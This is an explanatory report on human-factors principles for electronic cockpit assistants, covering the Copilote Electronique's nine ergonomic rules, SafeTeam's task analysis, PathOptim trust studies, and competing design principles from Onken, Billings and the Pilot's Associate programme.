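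All four pilots completed the mission. They followed PathOptim's routes for 62% to 73% of the flying time, but the share of events that counted as trust ranged from 33% for one pilot to 82% for another. The researchers then replayed each case of under-trust or over-trust, using eye-tracking, radio recordings and other data, to look for its cause. They turned the causes into requirements for PathOptim, then turned those requirements into general principles.

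In one case no green route was available because the pilot had forced an amber one. The software is required to detect such misuse and tell the pilot how to get the best out of the system. Another principle is that the pilot should know the margin for error, for instance that a route is best only if he is no more than five seconds late.

This method is strong because each principle addresses a problem somebody actually had, so a designer can find out specifically what went wrong. But a session with four pilots and one tool will miss many problems, and the principles won't cover those.

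The coding also depends on the researchers' view of when PathOptim was helpful, so a pilot who ignored a route for a good tactical reason would count as under-trusting. Trust tended to rise with the number of events, which Donnot and colleagues link to use of the tool. Some of the rise may come from how events were counted, because they included times when a pilot chose to use PathOptim without a new threat prompting it. A pilot who made many sensible requests would therefore have more events and a higher share of events coded as trust.

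### Starting from a task tree

The SafeTeam framework is for designers with little or no training in human factors. It is meant to give them roughly 80% of the benefit of a full analysis for 20% of the effort. Its main tool is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal down into smaller tasks and records the order or conditions in which people do them. For a landing, one branch might contain monitoring the speed, monitoring the track and announcing any deviation to the other pilot.

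Designers first draw the tree for the work as it is now, using interviews, observation or other methods. They mark who or what performs each task and whether it involves collecting information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out an action. They then copy the tree and change it to include the planned assistant. Finally, they list the new and affected tasks in a table, with the risks of each and possible remedies.

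SafeTeam's example is an assistant that predicts unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high to land safely. In the new tree, the software makes the prediction. The table shows which of the pilots' tasks this affects, including their monitoring of speed and flight path. The crew may break off a good landing if the software wrongly predicts trouble, or feel safe when they are not if it misses real trouble. The pilot monitoring may also become complacent.

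The table is useful for finding these side effects, which a designer who looked only at the prediction software could easily miss. The remedies are much vaguer. For complacency and nuisance alerts, SafeTeam suggests recurrent training and "appropriate" alert limits. For false predictions, the entry is still "to be decided".

SafeTeam also uses work analysis for a different purpose from the French researchers. Its seven design principles, such as sharing intentions and letting the human direct the system, come mainly from existing literature, and the task tree helps designers see where to apply them. This approach is quicker than three years of field study and lets a small team use other people's research, but it is less likely to find something missing from the literature, such as how a low-flying pilot moves a fuel check from one leg to the next.

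When SafeTeam published the framework in 2023, nobody had tested its final version. The project's later guide, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), reuses the task tree to help evaluators choose what to measure, such as workload or trust, once an assistant has been built.

### When a new tool changes the work

The guidelines from all of this research may not fit pilots' work once they have an assistant, because having one will change how they work. Pilots in the 1980s study, for example, flew without an assistant, although the purpose of studying them was to design one.

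SafeTeam calls this problem the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else unchanged. People adapt to a new tool, their new habits create new needs, and designers then change the tool again. For example, the pilot who skips his fuel check now has to remember it himself. If an assistant reliably carries the check over to the next leg, he may stop keeping track and then miss the check when the assistant fails.

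One response is to describe the future work before building anything, as SafeTeam does in its second task tree. Its questions for designers include what happens to a decision when the person making it no longer does the preceding analysis. Answering such questions can expose a problem early, but the answers are still guesses. SafeTeam says its method is mainly for improving existing systems and may need changes for an entirely new one.

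Mock-ups let operators correct some of the designers' guesses about how operators' work will change. In *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering*, Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues (2024) warn that designers must anticipate changes in the professions they design for. Their project is developing one assistant for business-jet pilots and for the supervisors of power, railway and telecommunications networks. The team first observed and interviewed operators. In workshops, it then showed them scenarios and then increasingly detailed mock-ups, and the operators corrected what seemed wrong.

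The team decided that the assistant should offer recommendations only when the operator asks, which protects the operator's authority. But pilots in the Telluride experiment also had to ask their assistant for help, and most soon stopped asking. The comparison is not exact, since they stopped partly because the answers were long, but pilots may not use a feature in the cockpit just because people accepted it in a workshop.

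Donnot and colleagues come closer to observing the future job because their pilots flew with a working tool, PathOptim, but they saw only the pilots' first encounters with it. A pilot who has used PathOptim for a year may have stopped planning routes mentally. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the work analysis after the assistant has been in use for some time.

This objection applies more to some rules than to others. The rule about mental effort depends largely on how much a person can think about at once and how fast the ground goes by, and an assistant changes neither. The rule about anticipation describes a habit, which an assistant could change. Pilots of single-seat aircraft prepare for trouble partly because nobody else will do it for them, and an assistant that prepares alternatives well could gradually remove that reason.

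## What are the ergonomic rules of the Copilote Electronique, and what does each one prevent?

IMASSA expected the companies to follow its nine ergonomic rules from the design phase onwards. The project's 1994 paper summarises most of them in a sentence each and gives no examples of cockpit behaviour, so the examples in this table are invented.

| Rule | Behaviour that follows it | Behaviour that breaks it |
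|---|---|---|
| Help the pilot anticipate | Five minutes before the front line, the assistant shows that a headwind will make the aircraft 40 seconds late | It reports the delay when the aircraft reaches the line |
| Accept a compromise between the ideal response and the mental effort it takes | With a missile site ahead, it offers one simple turn | It offers a route with five turns that saves a little fuel |
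| Adapt to each pilot's skills | It routes a novice over a large lake | It routes a novice over a small bridge that only an expert would spot in time |
| Be consistent, using one specialised expertise for each domain, such as strike or air defence | It always lists the safest escape route first | It lists the safest route first on one leg and the fastest first on the next |
| Know and respect its own limits | It marks a new type of missile as unknown and recommends no route past it | It draws a "safe" route that ignores the missile |
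| Use "what if" reasoning | Before the pilot accelerates, it shows how much fuel he would have left at the target | It waits until he has accelerated, then warns him about fuel |
| Fit the dialogue to the situation, the pilot's intentions and his workload | It holds a routine fuel message until he has finished evading a missile | It interrupts the evasion |
| Make the dialogue spatial and interactive, prefer speech to text, and avoid saturation | It draws the radar's coverage on the map and gives a two-word spoken alert | It prints the radar's coordinates, or reads out every detail |
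| Respect the pilot's logic of understanding | It highlights the ridge that will hide the aircraft after a turn | It displays a score of 0.83 for the turn |

Much of the evidence about pilots comes from a 1990 workshop paper by Amalberti, the lead author of the work behind the rules, and Champigneux, of the aircraft manufacturer Dassault. They do not connect their observations to the nine rules one by one, so matching each rule to a fact about pilots takes some inference.

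### Help with looking ahead

Pilots in the field study spent 50 to 65 minutes preparing a mission that took 45 to 60 minutes to fly. In the air they could think ahead only while the flight was stable. At the start of each leg they checked values such as speed and altitude. They then used quick plausibility checks to decide whether they could safely turn their attention to a later part of the mission.

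According to Amalberti and Champigneux, one of these checks was to compare the engine temperature in degrees Celsius with the speed in knots. The comparison has no basis in physics, but pilots used it because the two numbers should match in those flight conditions. They repeated such checks every 20 to 30 seconds.

A pilot at low level thinks about the next leg in short gaps between checks, so help with anticipation has to fit into one of those gaps. The assistant must keep projecting the flight forward to have the result ready when the pilot can look at it. This rule prevents reactive advice that arrives after he has made his own plan.

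The Copilote Electronique also has to work out what the pilot is anticipating. Some pilots in the study expected a radar to detect them and planned to accelerate when it did, so they slowed down beforehand to reach the target on time. Software that only compared their speed with the flight plan would have told them to speed up.

The software can provide this help through "what if" reasoning, which works out the consequences of an event or action before it happens. Deblon and colleagues argue that showing the pilot what will happen if he does nothing helps him reason about the situation as well as see it. Their example is the velocity vector, a symbol on the head-up display that marks the point the aircraft is heading for. A pilot at low altitude can place it level with the terrain peaks and see at once whether he will clear them.

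The 1994 paper applies the same idea to the assistant's own proposals. Once the pilot has picked one of a few options, the assistant should examine all of that option's consequences before carrying it out.

There are far too many possibilities to show. If ten kinds of incident could happen on each of eight legs, there would be 80 single incidents and 3,160 pairs. Deblon and colleagues' software kept a list of the incidents that could happen at a given moment and updated it as the leg went on, so that improbable ones did not fill it. An assistant would need to be even more selective, since a pilot with a few free seconds can use perhaps one such forecast.

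### Plans in terms a pilot can follow

Two of the rules concern whether the pilot can understand a proposal. The compromise rule matters when time is short. The rule about the pilot's logic applies even when he has plenty of time, because he may not understand the reasons given for a plan, even a simple one.

To follow the compromise rule, the assistant must estimate how long the pilot has to decide and how long he will take to understand each plan. It must then hold back any plan he doesn't have time to understand, even the best one. Deblon and colleagues built a version of this into their software, which chose a quicker but less optimal response to an incident when time was short. But the software based that choice on how long the response took to carry out, which is easier to estimate than how long a person takes to understand it.

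Amalberti and Champigneux justify the rule about the pilot's logic with studies of failed decision aids, which had found that less experienced operators interacted more with an aid and worked less well with one that reasoned optimally. They concluded that a novice needs a "glass box", a system whose knowledge and reasoning are close to his own.

A basic glass box only displays information in a form that the pilot understands quickly and without effort. A more demanding version also has to reach its decisions in a way that respects human reasoning, which severely limits what it can propose. Amalberti and Champigneux accept that limit because they think a restricted system may serve a novice better than an optimal calculation.

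The aim is to prevent "magic", in which the pilot can't follow the reasoning and believes the system blindly. A pilot could just as easily ignore an opaque system.

Someone raised a good objection to this rule at the 1994 workshop where the French team presented its work. If the electronic crewmember thinks like the pilot, both may make the same mistake. Two different methods of solving the problem might catch more errors.

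A designer could let the software search for a route by any method and then explain the result in the pilot's terms. For example, it could compare thousands of routes and then justify its choice by pointing to one ridge and one fuel figure. Amalberti and Champigneux's position partly allows this, since they reject complete imitation of the pilot on the grounds that computers and people are good at different things. Deblon and colleagues' position allows it less, because they wanted the pilot's ways of solving problems to form the basis of the system and not only its surface. The objection therefore applies in full to their design.

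Even with the mixed approach, the pilot may approve a flawed route. If the software chose the route for twenty reasons and shows him only one, he is checking a simplified account, and the problem may lie in one of the other nineteen.

### Fitting each pilot without surprising any of them

Novices and experts in the field study planned different routes for the same mission. Experts can find small landmarks from a fast, low aircraft, so they have more places to choose from. Novices looked for large landmarks, and their routes were longer overall. Both kinds of plan could achieve an acceptable result because each suited its author's abilities. If an assistant replaced a large landmark in a novice's route, such as a lake, with a small one, such as a bridge, the plan would be better in theory, but the novice would be less likely to find his way.

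The difference between novices and experts was clearest near the target. A radar threat forced all the pilots off their planned route, and the navigation system kept showing the direct heading to the target, which took no account of tactics. Novices followed this heading, while experts ignored it for 10 to 30 seconds (3 to 9 kilometres at 600 knots), flew back to the approach they had planned, and attacked from there.

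In this situation, the adaptation rule would have the assistant stop showing the novice the direct heading and instead work out a way back to the planned approach. The expert already knows where he is going and mainly needs the assistant not to interrupt him. Amalberti and Champigneux also concluded that intelligent guidance would probably have helped the novices.

The consistency rule is meant to prevent the assistant from behaving in ways the pilot can't predict. This was a particular risk because the project divided the work among several companies. Matra handled enemy aircraft, Dassault Electronique handled threats from the ground, Sextant handled the mission plan, and SAGEM handled the aircraft's own systems. Dassault Aviation handled the interface and the assessment of what the pilot was doing. If each company had consulted its own experts, a pilot facing a fighter and a missile site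 at the same time could have received two pieces of advice based on different styles of flying.

IMASSA's solution was to rely on one specialised expert for each operational domain, such as strike or air defence. But one person cannot supply everything the software needs. Dassault needed about a dozen experts just for a system to filter alarms from the engines, electrics, hydraulics and brakes. It makes more sense to read the rule as calling for one style of decision in each domain, with technical facts from as many people as necessary.

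Even on that reading, the rule doesn't cover a change of domain during a mission. The demonstration that began in 1994 was to include both strike and escort missions. A pilot on his way to bomb a target may meet enemy fighters and, within seconds, be doing the work of an air defence pilot. The rule doesn't specify which expert's style should then apply, or how the assistant should tell him that the style has changed.

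The best compromise between adapting the assistant to each pilot and keeping it homogeneous is probably to adapt some things before take-off and leave the rest fixed. The size of landmarks, the amount of detail in a message and the tasks a pilot prefers to do himself can depend on his experience, but the response to a threat would be the same for everybody. For example, a novice would get a lake as a landmark and an expert would get a bridge, but both would always see the safest escape route at the top of the list.

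Adaptation during the flight is much riskier. If the software classifies the pilot as tired halfway through a mission and starts treating him as a novice, the same radar warning will bring different advice than before, for a reason he can't see. The consistency rule is meant to prevent this kind of surprise.

In 1990 the technology made that problem less pressing. According to the summary of the workshop where Amalberti and Champigneux spoke, the pilot would be the one to adapt for the near future, because no AI system yet truly learned. Designers could only sort pilots into types in advance and write different settings for each type.

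### Knowing when to withhold advice

According to Amalberti and Champigneux, if a computer can always find the best solution to a problem, normal practice in aviation is to connect it directly to the aircraft and leave the pilot out. An assistant is for problems where no one can guarantee the best solution, such as a complex tactical situation. Because the assistant will sometimes be wrong, the pilot must still be able to judge its proposals, and in their concept he was free to refuse any proposal.

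The knowledge in the software also goes out of date. Enemies invent new tactics, and a new cockpit changes the task that the experts described. For combat between several aircraft, developers even had to create new strategies without rules from human experts, so a pilot would be wrong to assume that all the advice comes from proven experience.

The rule about limits prevents confident advice in situations the software wasn't built for. The software has to compare the current situation with the conditions under which its knowledge is valid. It might check whether every missile type on the display is in its database, how old the weather report is, and whether there are more enemy aircraft than it can handle. If a check fails, it should withhold the recommendation but keep showing the data, which the pilot may still be able to use.

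This works only for limits that somebody has written down, because the software can't check for a condition nobody thought of. Zhang and colleagues' diversion aid, for example, did not represent other traffic, so it could not detect that traffic was missing from its calculation when it recommended Hanover. A permanent note about the gap might not have helped much, since most of the pilots who received only recommendations overlooked the traffic despite a briefing on what the software used.

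An assistant can also be too cautious. If it withdraws its advice whenever any detail is uncertain, it will offer none for most of a combat mission, where nearly everything is uncertain. The rule needs a threshold for acceptable doubt, which IMASSA's summary does not include.

### When and how to communicate

Amalberti and Champigneux observed that crews dislike large amounts of raw data and want only the information they need, when they need it. The assistant therefore has to follow what the pilot is doing throughout the flight, so that, for example, it shows a message about the next waypoint while the pilot is navigating but not while the pilot is evading a missile.

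The 1994 paper suggests that detailed preparation could make the pilot's intentions easier to recognize. If the mission plan lists the actions he expects to take on each leg, the software can compare what he does with that list instead of guessing. The method is weakest when events have forced him off the plan, which is also when he is likely to be busiest. Pilots in the field study never flew the plan exactly as prepared, and the deviations tended to be larger among the less experienced, so intent recognition would be least reliable for the pilots who most need help.

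The preference for pictures over text had a long history at Dassault. Pilots of its fighters already flew using symbols on the head-up display, including the velocity vector, an energy cue and a synthetic runway with a guidance box. A position on a map is much easier to grasp than a pair of coordinates, and a pilot at 200 feet cannot look down long enough to read a paragraph.

Speech leaves the eyes free, but it is slow and competes with the radio. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a twelve-word sentence takes nearly five seconds. Speech therefore suits a short alert better than a comparison of three routes, which belongs on the display. "Interactive" presumably means the pilot can then ask for more detail.

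The "avoid saturation" part of the rule requires the assistant to discard information, and designers could easily discard the wrong things. Amalberti and Champigneux found that experts got much more out of a single dial than the handbook suggested, for example by comparing engine temperature with speed. If a designer replaced the temperature reading with the words "engine normal", the screen would be tidier, but the pilot could no longer make that check. A work analysis that recorded only the official use of each instrument would not reveal this use.

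### Silence against a timely warning

Pilots are often busiest when something has gone wrong, which is also when they most need certain messages. An assistant that withheld every message during high workload would withhold these too.

A designer could resolve this by giving each message a deadline. Suppose a fuel valve has stuck and the pilot must switch tanks within 60 seconds. He needs 5 seconds to take in the message and 10 to act on it, so it has to reach him within 45 seconds. The assistant can wait if he will finish evading a missile in 30 seconds, but it has to interrupt him if the evasion will last another 50.

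All of these times are estimates. Evading the missile may take longer than expected, and a frightened pilot may need more than 5 seconds to understand a message about a valve. If the designer adds a safety margin of 20 seconds, the message has to arrive within 25 seconds, and the assistant will now interrupt the pilot in both cases. Larger safety margins therefore lead to more interruptions.

The rule about anticipation partly solves this problem, because the assistant can sometimes warn the pilot before the busy period starts. A pilot who hears about low fuel pressure during a quiet stretch can switch tanks then. But an early warning depends on a forecast, and more of the forecasts will turn out to be wrong. The designer therefore has to choose between interrupting a busy pilot about a known problem and interrupting him earlier about a possible one.

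IMASSA's summary doesn't rank the rules, so an engineer at Matra and one at Dassault could both have followed it and still programmed opposite responses to the stuck valve.

### A readable plan against a better one

Another invented example shows how a worse plan can give a better result. An airliner has to divert, and the crew has 60 seconds before either plan requires a turn. The aircraft burns 100 kg of fuel a minute. The crew needs 15 seconds to verify each fact, such as the wind at a new altitude or the opening time of a military zone.

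| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on landing if the crew turns in time | 2,060 kg | 2,000 kg |
| Facts to verify | 6 | 3 |
| Time needed to verify them | 90 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Delay past the turning point | 30 seconds | None |
| Fuel burned flying on and coming back | 100 kg | None |
| Fuel on landing after verification | 1,960 kg | 2,000 kg |

Plan A would save 60 kg of fuel over plan B if the crew could follow it immediately. But while the crew verifies it, the aircraft flies on for 30 seconds and then needs another 30 to come back, which burns 100 kg. Plan B therefore uses 40 kg less, and the crew doesn't have to fly past the turn while still deciding.

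The crew could save time by accepting plan A without verifying it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that one of the plan's assumptions is out of date, in which case the aircraft would land with 1,400 kg of fuel. The average would be 1,994 kg, almost the same as for plan B. But if the required minimum is 1,500 kg, one crew in ten would land below it, so a crew responsible for the flight can't judge plan A by its average.

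If plan A saved 200 kg instead of 60, it would be better even after the delay. If the assistant had displayed both plans a minute earlier, the crew could have verified plan A and turned in time. The rule about compromise therefore favors a simpler plan only when checking takes longer than the time available and the loss from the simpler plan is small. Someone has to measure how long crews take to check plans before the software can apply the rule.

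### Which rules are precise enough to test?

None of the nine rules in the published summary contains a number. IMASSA may have given the companies fuller versions, and since it was also responsible for verification, it could have explained what it meant. A designer who has only the summary would have to supply much of the detail.

The consistency rule comes closest to being testable as written. The software should respond the same way to the same situation, and an engineer can check whether it does, although people could disagree about what counts as the same situation. The rule about respecting limits is also fairly precise where the designers have listed the limits. A recommendation about an unknown missile, for example, plainly violates it. For limits the designers haven't thought of, engineers have nothing to compare the software's behaviour with.

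Several rules would be testable if their missing details were filled in. The anticipation rule needs a minimum warning time. The rule about compromising between quality and effort needs a figure for how long a pilot takes to understand a plan. The rule about fitting the dialogue to workload needs a way to measure workload during the flight and a level above which routine messages must wait. "Avoid saturation" needs a maximum number of messages.

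Participants in the 1990 workshop distinguished real time for an avionics system, about 30 updates a second, from real time for a person, which they put at 1 or 2 seconds. A designer could start with 1 or 2 seconds as the limit on the assistant's response time, but this would not account for the time the pilot needs to understand the response.

You can easily check in the cockpit whether a design favors speech over text, but a design that does could still be bad if it read out long messages. According to the summary, "what if" reasoning is a method designers "may" use, so an assistant without it breaks no rule.

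The rules about adapting to personal skills and respecting the pilot's logic are the least precise. IMASSA's summary does not specify which skills matter or how much the assistant should change for each. For the pilot's logic, it refers designers to a model that expert pilots helped build. If the same experts then judge whether the assistant follows their logic, they are likely to approve it, but a novice may find it baffling.

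Vague rules have some advantages. The same nine rules had to cover engine failures, missile attacks and route planning, and a time limit that suits one wouldn't work for another. They could also draw an engineer's attention to a problem early, while the design was still easy to change. But a company could not use them to prove that it had finished the job, nor could IMASSA easily use them to prove otherwise.

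### The programme's retrospective and civil aviation

Hourlier, Grau and Amalberti (1999), in *The "Electronic Copilot," a Human Factors Approach to Pilot Assistance*, reviewed the programme's strengths and weaknesses in human factors and technology and drew lessons for civil aircraft. The programme was then in its final stage, five years after the start of a phase planned to last three. They also examined certification, whether industry was mature enough for such a system, and how well the work would carry over to civil aviation. Amalberti and Grau had both worked on the programme.

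The rules would have different effects in civil aviation. An airliner has two pilots, who may differ in experience, and an assistant that adapted to the captain could confuse the first officer. The pilots also talk to each other, so spoken messages would interrupt their conversation as well as the radio. However, a crew in cruise usually has minutes to consider a diversion, so it could check a plan that would be useless to a pilot at 200 feet.

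Certification would probably favour consistency over adaptation. If an assistant always behaves the same way, the manufacturer has to show that one pattern of behaviour is safe. An assistant with five settings for landmarks, three for message detail and four for sharing tasks has 60 combinations, and an inspector may reasonably ask about any of them.

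## What rules did other designers choose, and where do they disagree?

German and American designers wrote their own rules while IMASSA was writing its nine. The rules can conflict when two of them apply at the same moment in a flight, but most seem compatible otherwise.

### Onken's two requirements

Reiner Onken, whose group in Munich built CASSY and CAMA, thought that the many existing requirements for cockpit automation came down to two. His paper with Gerlach in Taylor and Reising puts them in a fixed order:

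1. The system must guide the crew's attention to the "objectively most urgent task or subtask".
2. If the crew is still overburdened after that, the system must use technical means to turn the situation into one the crew can handle normally.

Suppose an airliner is descending towards the altitude where it should level off while its crew discusses a change of runway. Under the attention requirement, the assistant points out the altitude. If the crew then has too much to do, the assistant takes on some of the work under the overload requirement. CASSY, for example, could recalculate the route by itself and tune a radio when a pilot said the name of the station.

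The order matters because an engineer who starts with overload will tend to automate whatever is easiest, a habit Gerlach and Onken blame for the shortcomings of older cockpits. Designers who start with the attention requirement must deal with situation assessment first, because software can't identify the most urgent task without it.

Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems*, wrote that designers could now turn the requirements of human-centred automation into "clear-cut specifications". But his two requirements depend on the words "objectively" and "overburdened", which designers still have to define.

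### Billings's principles

Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center began with the pilot's legal position. US regulations make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight, and give that pilot almost unlimited authority to ensure it. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, derives a chain of principles from this:

- The human operator must be in command.
- To command effectively, the operator must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing whoever or whatever is flying it.
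- To be involved, the operator must be informed.
- The operator must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must be predictable, because people recognise a failure by comparing it with normal behaviour.
- The automation must also monitor the operator, because people fail too.
- Each must know what the other intends, because it is hard to check work without knowing its purpose.

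The links between the principles are useful in design arguments. For example, an engineer who wants to remove a display has to show that the pilot will still know enough to stay involved.

Billings also worried about how reliable automation affects people. In two take-off accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently had not checked that the aircraft was set up correctly, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. He suggested that long experience of reliable warnings may have changed how the crews behaved.

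He added that designers should automate a function only for a good reason, and make it simple enough for a tired, distracted pilot of below-average ability. He also thought decision-making systems should probably not adapt as they gain experience, since that would make them less predictable. Onken's group chose differently, giving CASSY a component that adjusted its expectations to the individual pilot.

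### What pilots wanted from the Pilot's Associate

Zenyuh, Small and colleagues worked on the Pilot's Associate at the company Search Technology. The programme explored what artificial intelligence could do for a fighter pilot if it had the authority to rearrange displays, watch for errors, propose plans and carry out almost any procedure. The team interviewed pilots about how such a system should behave, and its paper in Taylor and Reising gives a sample of the principles they proposed:

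- The human has ultimate control and can override the system at any time.
- The system follows the human's lead, and monitors and supports the human rather than the other way round.
- The system must never seize control.
- The pilot can switch off part or all of it, for instance the error monitoring during deliberately unconventional flying.

All four rules protect the pilot's authority, but none requires the system to help, so an assistant that stayed switched off for the whole flight would satisfy them. Onken's requirements describe the help the system should give but don't specify who makes the final decision. Gerlach and Onken deal with that separately, by leaving decisions and the choice of goals to the crew.

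### Short lists and a long catalogue

*Human Factors Design Guide Update* (Ahlstrom, Longo and Truitt, 2001) instead catalogues automation guidelines in 15 sections for the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) design guide. It builds on a 1996 chapter about the maintenance of ground equipment, adds more than 100 guidelines, and removes guidelines that rested only on earlier authors' personal experience. "Shall" marks a guideline that comes from an authoritative source, such as a military specification, or is comparable to one. "Should" marks good practice that may involve trade-offs.

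The catalogue includes Billings's principle of command, but many items are far more specific. For example, designers should not provide a decision aid when the solution is obvious, when there is too little time to act on a decision, or when the task requires adapting to a novel situation. An aid that explains itself should give a short explanation first and more detail on request. The language model in the 2025 Telluride experiment gave long answers that frustrated many pilots, so it would not have met this guideline.

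A short list is most useful when a team is deciding what to build, because everybody can remember two requirements and test each proposed feature against them. A catalogue suits a reviewer who has a nearly finished design and wants to avoid overlooking anything. The Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, put cockpit guidance into a single document for a similar reason. FAA staff certifying new equipment had been searching through regulations, circulars and industry standards, some of them hundreds of pages long with only a few relevant pages.

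The catalogue's main weakness is that its guidelines can conflict. One is to let users decide when and how to use a decision aid. Another is to provide help automatically once the user is ignoring a critical amount of information, and a third is to avoid starting such help when the user may not want it. All three apply to an overloaded pilot who hasn't asked for help. Ahlstrom and colleagues acknowledge such trade-offs and recommend using the guidelines together with the advice of a human factors expert, who then has to decide which guideline takes priority.

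Cockpit designers also need to check whom a guideline was written for. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a new automation chapter for the standard that replaced the guide. They reviewed the literature for air traffic control and ground facilities, where users don't fly an aircraft while reading a display.

### Should the machine reason like the pilot?

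The French researchers wanted the assistant to reason in a way the pilot could follow. Billings also argues for familiar behaviour, because it makes failures easier to spot. If an autopilot normally levels off the way a pilot would, the pilot will notice when it starts too late, but if it always levels off strangely, the pilot may mistake a fault for its usual behaviour.

The best argument on the other side, from the 1994 workshop, is that a machine and a pilot who reason in the same way may make the same mistake. Aircraft designers already take this risk seriously with computers. According to Billings, some flight-critical functions run on two different pieces of software in separate processors, and a further module compares the results, though it would not detect an error that both programs shared.

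Lenz and Onken want to avoid the choice by giving the machine human cognitive abilities without human deficiencies. It may be impossible to separate the two, because software that copies a human skill could also copy the errors that come with it. Experts, for example, are quick because they recognise familiar patterns, but Gerlach and Onken point out that success at this can make people uncritical and lead them to ignore crucial cues.

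Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose a pilot and an assistant each judge the same 400 situations, and each is wrong in 20 of them. Both are wrong in 10 situations if they reason alike, but in only one if they reason independently. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the pilot has to decide who is right, and gets this wrong 10% of the time if the assistant's reasoning is easy to follow and 30% of the time if it is hard to follow.

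| | Reasons like the pilot | Reasons differently, hard to follow | Reasons differently, easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Disagreements | 20 | 38 | 38 |
| Disagreements the pilot settles wrongly | 2 | About 11 | About 4 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 12 | About 12 | About 5 |

With these numbers, every assistant improves on the pilot's 20 mistakes. But the benefit of independent reasoning disappears if the pilot can't tell which answer is right. An assistant that reasons differently and explains its reasoning well does best, but is also the hardest to build. Billings expected pilots to find poor machine decisions much harder to detect than faulty equipment, and wanted them to have access to the data behind any processed information.

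The table also assumes that the pilot has time to compare two answers, so independent reasoning is more useful to an airline crew planning a diversion than to a pilot at 200 feet.

Language models make this dispute more pressing because their mistakes can differ from a pilot's. A pilot might well catch the kind of omission that Yuan and colleagues found, since pilots don't tend to make it themselves. But because the omissions are inconsistent, the pilot could not learn when to expect them.

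### Should it infer the pilot's state of mind?

Zenyuh and colleagues saw good reason to try software that could estimate the pilot's intentions, workload and focus of attention. Experienced crews in two-seat tactical aircraft spoke to each other only about once every 10 to 15 seconds, which suggested that each member knew enough about the other to act without asking. Such software might be able to do the same.

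They concluded that such models did not work well enough, because the necessary information was inside the pilot's head and a machine lacked the intuition to interpret the outward signs. In interviews, pilots said they would accept help more readily if it depended on things they could observe themselves. The team therefore preferred rules such as "on final approach, landing gear should be fully extended". If the gear is still up, the pilot needs a warning whether he is tired, distracted or overconfident.

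Billings points out that a pilot who has decided to do nothing looks exactly like one who has failed to act. Asking the person may not help either. Cardosi and colleagues cite studies in which air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic had lower situation awareness than those who actively controlled it, though they might rate it as equally good.

However, some rules can't work without an estimate of the pilot's state. Onken's overload requirement applies only if the crew is overburdened, and the French rule on dialogue also depends on workload. Despite his doubts, Billings held that a machine needs information about the pilot's intentions to monitor the pilot. Otherwise it would treat every detour around a thunderstorm as an error. The MD-11 airliner, which was entering service as he wrote, was already designed to infer the pilots' intentions in certain phases of flight and adjust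 the aircraft and engines to match.

The two sides disagree less about intentions than they seem to. CASSY inferred the crew's intentions entirely from observable evidence, by comparing their actions with the flight plan and with a set of likely reasons for leaving it, such as avoiding a storm or breaking off a landing.

Workload is harder to observe, so designers estimate it indirectly. Later prototypes in Munich identified the crew's current tasks from eye movements, control inputs and speech, then added up the mental demand of each task. Ahlstrom and colleagues suggest monitoring how much information the user ignores and setting a separate threshold for each system. But pilots may ignore messages because they are overloaded or because they have decided the messages are useless.

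A designer can allow for such errors by limiting what the assistant does based on a guess. If it wrongly classifies the pilot as busy, holding back a routine message for 20 seconds does little harm, but holding back a fuel warning could lead to the loss of the aircraft. Zenyuh and colleagues' insistence on observable facts is therefore most convincing for urgent warnings and for actions the assistant takes by itself.

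### Who decides what is "objectively" urgent?

In CASSY, the crew accepted a flight plan, and the software used pilot handbooks and air traffic regulations to work out which actions the plan required. It compared those actions with what the crew was doing, allowing for tolerances, then ranked the resulting messages and issued the most important one first. The ranking therefore depended on the crew's goals, the people who wrote the procedures and the designers who set the tolerances.

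There is a strong case for letting software do this, because a crew that has fixed its attention on the wrong problem will have trouble noticing the mistake. The captain of the China Airlines 747 was attending to a failed engine and missed the plane's roll, which was more urgent regardless of anything he knew about the engine.

The Telluride experiment gives some recent support for assistants that speak up, since pilots who received short, unprompted warnings did better on the second flight than those who had to question the assistant. The two kinds of help also differed in content and length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of waiting to be asked. Still, it offers no support for an assistant that follows the pilot's lead so closely that it never speaks first.

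The argument against having software rank problems is that it can rank only those it has data on. Suppose the crew smells smoke that no sensor has detected, and the aircraft drifts 300 feet from its assigned altitude while they look for the source. The assistant will rank the altitude deviation as the most urgent problem. One reminder is useful, but repeated reminders will interfere with dealing with a possible fire.

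The interviewed pilots wanted to be able to switch off error monitoring for a similar reason. A pilot who deliberately departs from the handbook will appear to be making one mistake after another. But a pilot who misjudges what matters may also switch off the monitoring when it should stay on.

Goals can also conflict. A transport crew may want to reach a drop zone on time and also stay away from a missile site, and no handbook specifies how much extra danger is acceptable to avoid a given delay. Somebody has to set that trade-off before the flight, and calling the result "objective" makes it harder for the crew to question.

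The word is easiest to justify for hazards that nearly every crew would rank the same way, such as hitting the ground, stalling or running out of fuel. For other tasks, the assistant can at most identify what is most urgent given the crew's stated goals and its data.

### May a system ever take control to prevent a crash?

The pilots interviewed for the Pilot's Associate said the system must never seize control. Zenyuh and colleagues thought this principle was incomplete and added an exception for saving the pilot's life.

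The argument for the exception is that an unconscious pilot can't use the authority that the principle protects. A warning also works only if somebody reacts to it, although Billings credits ground proximity warning systems, which came into airliners in 1975, with a sharp decline in accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground.

Onken's overload requirement doesn't cover an unconscious crew, because such a crew can't handle any situation normally. The Munich researchers later added a rule that, as a last resort, the system may take over a task if the crew can't perform it and the consequences of failure would be too severe.

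Plans for smaller crews make the question more important for airliners. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluates simulator experiments that EASA commissioned on such operations, including flights on which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other is alone at the controls. If the lone pilot collapses, there may be nobody to respond to a warning.

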